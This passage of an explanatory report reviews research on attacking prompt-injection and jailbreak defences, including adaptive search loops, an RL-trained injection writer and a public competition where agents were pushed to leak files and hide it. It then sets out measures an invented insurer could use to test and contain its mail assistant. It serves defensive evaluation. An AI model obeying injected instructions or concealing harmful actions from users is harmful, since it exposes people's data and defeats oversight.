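| Adaptive attack | The same, plus time to study the defence | Weaknesses in that particular defence | These attackers failed although they knew the defence |
| Expert red teaming | Days to months of skilled work | Attacks that need a new idea, including routes around the model | These experts found nothing in that time |
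| Open competition | Prizes of $20,000 to $40,000 in two recent cases, plus the cost of running it | Rare ideas from a large group | Hundreds of people with a reason to succeed failed |

GCG, a well-known method that adjusts a short string of text piece by piece, sets the upper end of the range for automated search. It uses 256,000 queries to produce one string (500 steps of 512 queries each). Expert effort is harder to measure, but the firm that found the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot spent about three months on it.

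*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that begins after the defenders have settled their design and can use any knowledge of it that the threat model allows. It also recommends combining attacks case by case. Suppose three attacks each break 30% of scenarios, and no scenario is broken by more than one of them. An attacker who can use all three will succeed in 90% of scenarios, but a report on the best single attack would give 30%.

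### Nine defences for image classifiers

Researchers working on image classifiers learned about weak attackers years before language models became common in offices. They studied adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that a person sees no difference but the classifier gives the wrong label. Attackers usually find these with the gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's error. They change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

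Many defences made the gradient useless, for example by resizing each image at random or passing it through a clean-up step that has no usable gradient. The usual attack, which follows the gradient, then failed even though misleading images still existed. Athalye and colleagues re-tested nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, using the threat model in each paper. Seven relied on making the gradient useless, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two trained the classifier on adversarial examples and performed as their designers had claimed.

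The table shows the share of images that four of the defeated defences still classified correctly under attack.

| Defence | Designers' own test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Compressing or rebuilding the image | Over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image closer to normal ones | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, which rewrites pixel values, with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

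The new attacks needed only modest changes to the old ones. If *f* is the classifier and *g* is a clean-up step that leaves an image *x* nearly unchanged, the attacker can run *g* as normal but ignore it when calculating the gradient:

gradient of *f*(*g*(*x*)) at *x* ≈ gradient of *f* at *g*(*x*)

The approximation is rough, but it works well enough over many steps. If a defence makes random choices, the attacker averages the gradient over many of those choices. The designers of the random resizing defence had considered such an attack and dismissed it as "computationally impossible".

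Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a test attack is too weak. An attacker with more knowledge should do at least as well as one with less, and larger changes to the image should not make an attack less successful. The designers' tests of thermometer encoding failed the first check. Attackers with full access left its accuracy at 80%, while images prepared on a different model cut it to 67%. The designers could have concluded from these figures that the full-access attack wasn't working properly.

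### Twelve defences for language models

In 2025 Nasr and colleagues, including Carlini, who had also worked on the 2018 re-test, re-tested defences for language models. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They chose 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero.

Their main automated attack is a loop. A language model writes an attack text, the software runs it against the defended system, and another model scores the outcome from 1 to 10. The software keeps the most promising texts and prompts for improved versions, for up to 800 queries. The table gives attack success rates against seven of the defences on a sample of AgentDojo cases, with two different underlying models. "Fixed" is AgentDojo's standard attack text.

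| Defence | How it works | Gemini 2.5 Pro: fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive | GPT-5 Mini: fixed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | Scans text for injections | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
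| PromptGuard | Scans text for injections | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard | Scans text for injections | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| Model Armor | Scans text for injections | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | Repeats the run without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any of the seven defences helped. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it had a 0% success rate against PIGuard and MELON, but the adaptive attack succeeded against both in most cases.

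The other five defences did no better. Meta-SecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2%. StruQ, which also relies on training, failed in every case tested. Adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 98% of the time against RPO, both of which are defences against jailbreaks. Data Sentinel hides a secret key in a test prompt and checks whether incoming text stops the model from repeating it. Its designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues got past it every time.

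Part of the rise comes from extra attempts, because the fixed attack used one text and the search had up to 800 queries. The attackers could also see each scanner's confidence score, which an outsider who emails a company's assistant normally can't. Against MELON with Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without information about how the defence worked, and in 95% with it.

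Nasr and colleagues conclude that defences based on prompts add no robustness. The results for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that conclusion, but Spotlighting cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, which is too large a drop to dismiss. They expect a bigger budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, and they may be right, but they didn't test it. Resisting attacks also reduced usefulness. With PIGuard, the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed fell from 74% to 39%.

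Nasr and colleagues' twelve defences leave out designs in which the agent settles its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because an injection can't change the plan and most of the test attacks would be certain to fail. These designs suit fewer tasks, since an agent often has to read an email to know what to do next.

As a group, people did better than the search program. More than 500 participants competed for $20,000 across 40 challenges and, according to Nasr and colleagues, beat every one. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the program attempted, at least one person succeeded in each, while the program succeeded in 69%. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The comparison favours the group because it had many independent starts and the program had one. A few combinations of model and defence also show a human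 success rate of 0.0% per submission, so the perfect total must depend on very few successes or on a looser scoring rule.

### The attacker behind a rate of 8.7%

A month later, *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Ramakrishnan and Balaji, 2025) reported that layered defences cut the attack success rate from 73.2% to 8.7%. The tests covered assistants that answer questions from retrieved documents, using seven models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1.

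| Defences switched on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| A filter on incoming documents | 41.0% |
| The filter, plus prompts that mark documents as untrusted | 23.4% |
| Both, plus a check on the model's answer | 8.7% |

This test uses 847 attack texts, made by varying 200 templates. None of the texts changed in response to a defence, and Ramakrishnan and Balaji acknowledge that adaptive attackers could develop ways around their defence. The filter works partly by comparing each document with known attacks, so it should work best against attacks that resemble them.

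The overall success rate also depends on the mix of obvious and sophisticated attacks in the list. The filter alone cut the success of the most obvious attacks by 78% but that of the most sophisticated by only 42%, and most of the attacks that got past all three layers were sophisticated. An attacker who skipped the obvious ones would succeed more than 8.7% of the time. For a typical model, 8.7% of the list is about 74 texts, and an attacker who knew which ones worked could send only those.

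The result still suggests that these layers would stop many people who copy old attacks from the internet, while wrongly flagging 5.7% of harmless documents. But the layers are a scanner, a set of prompts and an output check, and the adaptive attacks of 2025 defeated similar defences. The 8.7% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of a determined attacker's chance of success.

### 271,588 attempts on 13 models

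*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of a three-week public competition on indirect prompt injection, which the security firm Gray Swan ran with AI developers and the British and American government AI institutes. The 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes and made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The prize money came to about 15 cents per attempt, excluding the cost of running the models and the unpaid time of everyone who won nothing.

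The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that use tools such as email, 15 for coding agents and eight for agents that operate a screen. They used four in a trial round and left those out of the main results. In one scenario, a user asks the agent for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing message in the inbox. The attacker has to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

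Participants also had to hide the attack from the user. Two judges checked each entry:

- The tool judge, an ordinary program, checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action.
- The prompt judge, a language model, scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether it concealed the attack. The answer had to score above 7 on each.

Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the tool judge, and two used only the prompt judge. Participants saw the agent's response before they decided whether to submit it, and the success rate counts all attempts, submitted or not.

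No model resisted every attack. The attack success rate was highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5%, and was 4.8% for Kimi K2. The lowest rates quoted were for the three Claude models, at 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. More capable models were not reliably safer, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge despite their different attack success rates.

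The requirement to hide the attack lowers these rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about 53% of those, which gives its overall rate of 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 concealed the action only 23.7% of the time, so its overall rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. The 2% is the more relevant figure for a company that would suffer from a stolen file whether or not the employee noticed.

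The success rate per attempt also doesn't show how much of a system is open to attack. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants broke it in 13 of the 37 main scenarios. For all models, the number of successes kept rising roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants had not run out of successful attacks after three weeks.

Dziemian and colleagues then ran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. How well an attack transferred depended on which model it had first worked against.

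| Model the attack first worked on | Success against other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Testers often develop attacks on a free model such as Qwen because they can run it as much as they like. If those attacks then fail against a stronger model, the failure is only weak evidence that the stronger model is secure. An equally long list of attacks that had worked against the strongest available model would be a much harder test.

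One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The main advantage of a competition over a small team is that it is more likely to include someone who has such an idea. The average participant's results are therefore a poor measure of what the best participant can do.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability because participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. Most real attackers know less, and the organisers had also switched off the vendors' extra filters. But the rates average over weak and strong attempts, so a skilled attacker with the same information could exceed them.

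### Attackers that train on their own failures

A competition takes weeks to organise, so researchers have tried to automate attackers' skill. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write prompt injections. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well.

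The obstacle is that almost every early attempt fails. The training method compares the scores *R* within a group of attempts and calculates how much better than average each one was:

advantage of attempt *i* = (*R*<sub>*i*</sub> − mean of *R*) / standard deviation of *R*

If every attempt scores 0, the attacking model learns nothing, because the scores don't distinguish between attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore had another language model estimate the chance that each new text was better than the best so far. Failed texts can then get different scores, so the attacker can improve before its first success.

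The attacker has 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and made at most 260 queries for each pair of user task and attack goal.

| Target | Best fixed template | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, banking tasks only | 5.7% | 12.6% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, hardest tasks only | 3.1% | 21.9% |

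The templates had one attempt per case and the trained attacker had up to 260, so the gap doesn't measure skill alone. A further experiment separates the effect of skill from that of extra attempts. On banking tasks with GPT-5 nano as the target, the full method succeeded in 36.6% of cases. The same small attacker model, untrained and choosing the best of its attempts, succeeded in 17.4%. Training and the comparison scores together roughly doubled the success rate, and repeated attempts account for the rest.

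Chen and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded against Meta-SecAlign-70B in 21.9% of cases, far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached. Nasr and colleagues gave their search more queries, a much larger model to write the attacks, and access to the target's full output. The two groups also used different tasks. Chen and colleagues' percentages match seven successes and one success in 32 cases, which is a small sample. Someone who stopped after the weaker test would have thought the defence far stronger than it was.

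### Would a real attacker go to this trouble?

Many security practitioners doubt that these results matter to them. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) state the objection in their title, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. Their project followed a 2022 seminar that opened with a survey of practitioners called "Why do so?" According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they worked with people from industry and could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients.

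The argument behind the title goes roughly as follows:

1. Attackers use the cheapest method that works.
2. Crude methods often work, so attackers rarely need sophisticated ones.
3. Research attacks often assume access that outsiders don't have.
4. Success rates from such research therefore overstate the danger, and expensive defences against them may be a poor use of money.

The case is strongest for detectors that outsiders can't see or query. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes it for software that looks for intruders in network traffic. An attacker can't obtain the detector's gradients, has no convenient way to test traffic against it, and can't alter one feature of the traffic without affecting others. Simple changes made blindly are more practical. Research can also exaggerate how well attacks that need only queries work. Papers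 have reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries against image classifiers, but *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found such attacks less effective against commercial cloud services and attributes the difference to common mistakes in the earlier tests.

However, an attacker does not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. Against language models, other methods work better than gradients. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of the 12 defences and succeeded in 96% of cases, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. Their most successful attackers wrote ordinary sentences, as a criminal would.

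The more important reply is that AI makes skilled attacks easier. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method lowers the barrier to attack, since it needs only a small model and the ability to send queries. An attacker could also prepare texts on one model and use them on another, although success varies by target. Texts prepared on GPT-5 nano for one fixed goal worked in 45.0% of trials on GPT-4o mini but in 1.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one person needs the skill, because others can copy a text that works.

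This shows what attackers could do cheaply, not that they are doing it. The researchers who published EchoLeak and its successors knew of no victims. For now, a fixed list of recent attacks is probably a reasonable guide to most of the attacks an ordinary company's assistant will face, and Nasr and colleagues agree that scanners are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. The adaptive rate is the better guide to what happens when a competent attacker targets that company. The realism objection is a good reason to report both rates rather than leave out the higher one, especially as skilled attacks are getting cheaper.

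### How to state a result

Athalye and colleagues ask designers to make claims that others can test, with the attacker's limits and knowledge written into the claim. For an office assistant, a complete statement might contain these parts:

| Part | Invented example |
|---|---|
| System and date | The mail assistant, with its filter on, as it ran from 2 to 6 November 2026 |
| Attacker | Two experienced testers with an automated search program |
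| Knowledge | They knew how the filter worked but could not see its scores |
| Budget | Five working days and up to 800 attempts in each scenario |
| Goal | Make the assistant send a confidential file to an outside address |
| Result | No success in 40 scenarios |

Nobody could check the shorter claim that "the assistant blocks prompt injection" or tell when it had stopped being true. The full statement doesn't cover what a third tester or a second week might have found. Even for the same testers, the success rate across similar scenarios could be as high as 7.5%, by the rule of three.

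The date matters because the vendor may change the assistant, and an attacker in 2027 will probably have better search programs than the testers had. If the vendor adjusts its filter after reading the results, the statement describes only the old version, and the testers need to attack the new one knowing what changed.

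## Choosing and combining measures for an AI system at work

Suppose an insurer with 2,000 staff wants to give an AI assistant access to their mail and to its 600,000 claims files. Claimants, garages and lawyers write to the company every day, so almost anyone can give the assistant text to read. The insurer must make four decisions, and each needs different measures. All figures for the insurer are invented.

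| Decision | What the insurer needs to know | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Buy | Does the assistant do the work, and how often do attacks on it succeed? | Tasks completed and attack success rate, from the same tests |
| Connect | How much could one successful attack reach? | Files, payments and outside addresses within reach |
| Limit | Which permissions add a lot of danger and little use? | Reach of each permission, and how often staff use it |
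| Switch off | Is an attack under way, and how fast can staff stop it? | Alarms, and time to detect and contain |

### Success rate and reach

The insurer has 1,200 claims handlers. Any of them can open every claims file, but each works on no more than 500 at a time. The assistant has the same permissions as the employee using it, so a hidden instruction in one handler's mail could reach all 600,000 files. If attackers make 100 attempts a year, the insurer can estimate its yearly loss as:

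expected loss = attempts × success rate × files reached per success × cost per file

Suppose 1% of attempts succeed and each exposed file costs the insurer $20. The insurer then removes one permission, so that the assistant can open only the files assigned to its user.

| Files the assistant can open | Success rate | Files one success can reach | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every claims file | 1% | 600,000 | $12 million |
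| Only the user's assigned files | 1% | 500 | $10,000 |

Attackers fool the model as often as before, so a test that counted any theft of a claims file would give a success rate of 1% in both cases. Even if an attacker wrote to all 1,200 handlers and succeeded 12 times, the thefts would expose at most 6,000 files.

Reach is also more dependable than the success rate, which varies with the attacker. A skilled attacker might succeed in 50% of attempts instead of 1%, but each success would still reach at most 500 files, provided that the file store, not the model, enforces that limit. An administrator can check the limit by counting permissions.

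The count can still be too low, because a handler's mailbox may contain old claims as attachments, or a link that resets the password to another system. An attacker might want to falsify a claim instead of stealing a file. For that attack, reach is the amount of money the assistant can move without a person's approval. If it can make 20 payments a day of up to $2,000 each, the reach is $40,000 a day. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026), a set of proposals for public discussion, suggests transaction limits and extra approval for sensitive operations.

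Removing a permission disrupts some work, since handlers sometimes cover for absent colleagues. The insurer can use usage logs to estimate how much. If only 2% of the assistant's tasks involve files assigned to someone else, the insurer can remove the general permission and let handlers request access to a single case for a day.

### Seven measures and their weak points

| Step | Formula or count | When | What it misses | How people could game it |
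|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and threat model | AI connections on the list ÷ all those that a search finds | Monthly, and before each new connection | AI features that the search doesn't recognise | List the assistant but leave out its tools |
| Acceptance tests | Successful attacks ÷ attack scenarios; tasks completed ÷ tasks tried | Before purchase and before each new connection | Attacks that nobody tried | Choose easy scenarios |
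| Re-tests | The same rates, compared with the previous test | After every known change to the model or tools, plus a small weekly set | New kinds of attack | Block the exact test texts |
| Planted attacks | Planted attacks that someone detects ÷ all planted attacks | Monthly, without notice | Attacks subtler than the planted ones | Warn the staff on duty |
| Logs and incidents | Actions traced to a request ÷ actions sampled; incidents per 10,000 tasks | Weekly | Attacks that nobody noticed | Define "incident" narrowly |
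| Outside reports | Number of valid reports; median days to reply and to repair | Monthly | Flaws that finders keep to themselves | Dismiss valid reports |
| Time to detect and contain | Minutes from the first harmful action to the alarm, and from the alarm to the cut-off | After each incident, and in a quarterly drill | Attacks that nobody ever detects | Start the clock at the alarm |

### Before the assistant reads any mail

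The insurer can't test a connection it doesn't know about. In a preliminary NIST draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) warn that AI features inside purchased software can be hard to identify. They recommend that companies using AI in their cyber defences keep an inventory of models, keys, agents and data, with their integrations and permissions. The insurer needs the same kind of inventory for its claims assistant. If a search finds 50 AI connections and 46 of them are in the inventory, coverage is 92%.

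Each connection also needs a threat model. For the mail connection, the attacker is anyone with an email address. They can send text but can't log in, and they want medical records or a fraudulent payout. To check for attackers it has overlooked, the insurer could use NIST's (2026) draft taxonomy of attacks on agents. It could also use the top-ten lists of risks for language-model applications and for agents published by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security. But going through these lists doesn't show how well an assistant resists any of the risks on them.

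For the acceptance test, staff write 60 scenarios based on the insurer's own work, with invented claimants. In one, a handler asks the assistant to summarize a garage's repair estimate that contains a hidden instruction to send the claimant's file to an outside address. Staff run each scenario on two competing assistants, with and without the attack.

| | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks | 95% interval for the attack success rate |
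|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 54 of 60 (90%) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 1.7% to 13.7% |
| Assistant B | 33 of 60 (55%) | 0 of 60 (0%) | 0% to 6.0% |

The difference in successful attacks could easily be due to chance, but the difference in completed tasks almost certainly isn't. If the insurer can limit each user's assistant to 500 files, Assistant A is probably the better purchase. If it can't, neither assistant has passed a strict enough test. The true success rate of attacks on Assistant B could be as high as 6%, and one successful attack would reach every file.

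Combining the two columns into one score would hide this choice. Megas and colleagues warn that a combined measure such as F1 can hide the kind of error that matters most to an organisation. The insurer should also set its pass mark before the test, because a team that is keen to buy will find reasons to exclude the scenarios that its preferred system failed.

### How many failures should raise an alarm?

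Megas and colleagues note that sometimes the only way to learn what a change to a model will do is to make the change and test the result. Since vendors can change a hosted assistant without notice, the insurer also needs to run a small test every week.

Suppose it runs 40 independent attack scenarios each week, and 1% of them normally succeed against the assistant. The chance of at least one success in a normal week is 1 − 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or 33%. The table compares how three alarm rules would perform if an unannounced change increased the success rate to 10%.

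| Successes needed for an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a normal week | Chance of noticing the change in its first week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 99% |
| 2 | 6% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 78% |

The first rule would give staff a false alarm about every third week, and they would soon stop taking alarms seriously. The third would give them one about every two and a half years, with a 5% chance of missing the change two weeks in a row. The insurer could reasonably choose either of the stricter rules, depending on how much a single successful attack can reach.

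The test texts also lose value with use. If the vendor's filter learns to block them, the result will improve even if the assistant is no safer. The insurer can replace some of the texts each month and keep the others for comparison.

### Planting attacks in live mail

Tests in a separate environment can't show whether anyone would notice a real attack. The insurer's security staff can find out by sending harmless attacks to real mailboxes. For example, a planted email might tell the assistant to open a fake claims file that nobody has a reason to use. Staff record whether the assistant obeyed and whether the monitoring system raised an alarm. They should use only fake files and internal addresses, so that an attack that succeeds harms nobody.

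The share of planted attacks that monitoring detects also helps to interpret the number of real ones:

estimated real attacks = real attacks detected ÷ detection rate

If monitoring detects 15 of 20 planted attacks (75%) and six real ones, we can estimate that there were eight real attacks, two of them undetected. The true number will be higher if real attackers hide better than the testers do.

Three months without a detected attack is more reassuring when the detection rate is high. The chance that every attack would go unnoticed is about 6% for two attacks at a 75% detection rate, and about the same for ten attacks at a 25% rate.

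### Which incidents to count

An insurer that adopted the newest American definition of an AI incident could suffer a serious attack and still report no incidents. The definition comes from NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices. In the title, "super intelligence" means AI. An executive order told agencies to use the new term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

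The three agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. Actions directed by an attacker don't count as uninstructed, so it would not be a control incident if hidden text in a garage's estimate made the assistant send 500 files to a criminal. This definition makes sense for the document's main audience, organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents and worry that an agent will exceed its task unprompted. But the insurer needs to count prompt injections separately.

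The insurer should also count near-misses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the agencies' version as an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. The insurer could extend this to attacks by recording a near-miss when the assistant tries to email a file and a permission check stops it. If near-misses rise while incidents stay level, the limits are working, but either the model has become easier to fool or more people are attacking it.

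All of these counts depend on logs. NIST's May proposals include logging prompts, retrieved content, tool calls, actions, identities and approvals, and protecting the logs against tampering where appropriate. Each week the insurer could pick 100 of the assistant's actions and try to trace each one to an employee's request and the text the assistant had read. If staff can trace only 88, they can't reliably tell whether an attacker caused the other 12. The logs will contain claimants' medical details, so they need protection too.

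The insurer may also be the victim of another company's agent. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The insurer can't rely on the other company to keep or share its records, so its own systems should log visits from outside agents.

### A route for outside reports

Outsiders found EchoLeak, its successors and the hidden-text attack on Copilot for Word. Outsiders may also find flaws in the insurer's system, such as a claimant who receives somebody else's details or a researcher who tests it. Without a published address for reports, these people may say nothing or go straight to the press. If the insurer built the assistant itself, the reports it receives may be the only record of such a flaw, since the CVE catalogue normally omits in-house systems.

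According to National Law Review, the preparations in the agencies' October document include channels for receiving reports. Megas and colleagues rank work from 1 (highest priority) to 3 (lowest). They give handling vulnerability reports a 1 for resisting AI-enabled attacks but a 3 for securing AI systems, where they consider standard practice sufficient.

Standard practice doesn't suit an attack that works only sometimes, because staff may try it once, see it fail, and dismiss a real flaw. A report should include the exact text of the attack, the date, the connected tools, how many attempts were made, and how many succeeded. The insurer also needs a contact at the vendor, because it can't retrain the model itself.

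Researchers may fear legal action, so the insurer should state what they may do. It could promise not to sue anyone who tests only with their own claim and stops as soon as another person's data appears. A rise in valid reports after such a promise would probably be good news.

### How fast staff can cut the assistant off

The damage from one successful attack depends on both reach and time. An attacker can't take more files than the smaller of these two numbers:

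- the files within reach
- copying speed × (time to detect + time to contain)

Suppose the assistant can copy 20 files a minute, monitoring takes 45 minutes to detect the attack, and staff take another 15 to cut off access, by which time the assistant could have copied 1,200 files. It could copy all of a handler's 500 files in 25 minutes, so cutting the response from an hour to half an hour would protect none of them. But for an auditor who needs access to all 600,000 files, the same cut would halve the number copied, from 1,200 to 600.

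MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks and agent failures may be over before anyone can respond. The insurer could automatically suspend the assistant's access if it opens 50 files within ten minutes. At 20 files a minute, the assistant would reach that limit in two and a half minutes. An attacker who knew the rule could still copy 49 files every ten minutes, or about 7,000 a day, so the insurer would also need a daily limit.

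Average detection time leaves out attacks that nobody detects. A better measure is the share of planted attacks that staff contain within an hour, counting undetected attacks as failures. If staff detect 15 of 20 planted attacks but contain only 12 within the hour, the result is 60%.

Megas and colleagues recommend reducing an AI system's access during an incident, using logs to identify the problem, and restoring a stable version of the model. A customer usually can't restore an earlier version of a hosted assistant, but it can disconnect the assistant from the mail and claims files. NIST also proposes testing that containment worked before restoring access.

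The insurer should decide in advance who may switch the assistant off and what would justify it, such as the assistant opening a fake file outside a planned test. A quarterly drill should include handling claims without the assistant. If the staff can't do that, managers will hesitate to switch it off during a real attack.

### Guidance that is still in draft

Much of the official guidance on agents is unfinished. The publication page for the Cyber AI Profile by Megas and colleagues lists only the draft of December 2025, and the comment period closed in January 2026. NIST received more than 1,400 comments, many about agents. In May it proposed adding advice on agents where it is most relevant, instead of giving them a separate section or emphasising them throughout.

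SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) describes a NIST programme to develop technical standards for agents. NIST is also preparing AI-specific versions of its standard catalogue of security controls. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces plans to update the agency's incident-response guidance and clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility.

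That division matters to the insurer because the vendor controls the model and may hold some of the logs. Until the guidance is ready, the insurer can use the contract to require things such as notice of model changes, access to logs and a deadline for answering security reports.

Technology Policy Institute (2026) summarised what organisations asked for when NIST sought advice on securing agents. The most frequent requests included minimal permissions, a separate identity for each agent, fixed rules enforced outside the model, monitoring with a way to undo actions, and standardised evaluation. Respondents also cited both of OWASP's lists. Their filings do not show how many companies already take these precautions.

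### When a measure becomes a target

Many security practitioners worry that measurement turns into compliance, where staff work to satisfy an auditor instead of stopping attackers. The argument has three steps:

1. Managers reward staff for improving a number.
2. Some ways of improving the number are easier than improving security.
3. Staff will tend to choose the easier ways, so the number gets better while security doesn't.

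If the insurer promised its security team a bonus for having fewer than five incidents a quarter, the team could meet the target by searching the logs less often. Outside pressure can have the same effect. The law firm Pillsbury expects that NIST's work on agents may eventually influence procurement requirements and vendor checks, which would give vendors a reason to do whatever passes those checks.

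The insurer can make measures harder to game by pairing them. A team that searches the logs less often will report fewer incidents, but it will also detect fewer planted attacks. A vendor that makes its assistant refuse more requests will lower the attack success rate, but the assistant will complete fewer tasks. Pairing only works if someone outside the team plants the attacks and chooses the tasks. Pairing also doesn't help with attacks that nobody has thought of.

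### An assurance case for the insurer

An alternative to a scorecard is an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and the assumptions behind it. Safety engineers have long used such arguments for railways and nuclear plants. The insurer's main claim might be that one malicious email cannot expose more than 500 claims files through the assistant. This claim depends on four supporting claims.

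| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant opens only the user's assigned files | 200 test requests for other files all failed | The file store checks every request | The assistant opens one unassigned file |
| Nobody has more than 500 assigned files | A daily count | The count includes temporary access | A count above 500 |
| Mailboxes contain no other claims files | A scan of 100 mailboxes | The scan recognises claims in attachments | An old claims list in somebody's mail |
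| An attack can't spread to another employee's assistant | The assistant needs approval to send mail or save shared files | Staff notice hidden instructions before they approve | A planted instruction that spreads |

The last claim is the weakest. In the attack on Copilot for Word, the hidden instructions were in white type and the infected report looked like a colleague's ordinary work, so a handler would probably approve it. The insurer could use ordinary software to remove hidden text before the assistant saves a file, but visible instructions might still get through. A more accurate main claim would be that one email can't expose more than 500 files *per affected employee*.

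A chain of plausible claims can support a doubtful conclusion. If each of four independent claims has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81%.

An assurance case can become paperwork too, because its writers usually want approval and look for evidence that supports their case. The insurer should therefore pay somebody outside the project to try to refute it. In the NIST draft *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, Witte (2026) recommends using registers of technology risks to inform a company's overall view of its risks. The insurer could enter each doubtful assumption in such a register, so that its directors know which assumptions they are accepting when they approve the assistant.

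The assurance case is most useful when something changes. If the vendor gives the assistant a tool that searches shared drives, the 200 failed requests no longer support the first claim, because none of them used that tool. A scorecard would still show last month's good results, but anyone who checked the assurance case would know which test to repeat. The insurer could then disconnect the claims files until staff had repeated that test.
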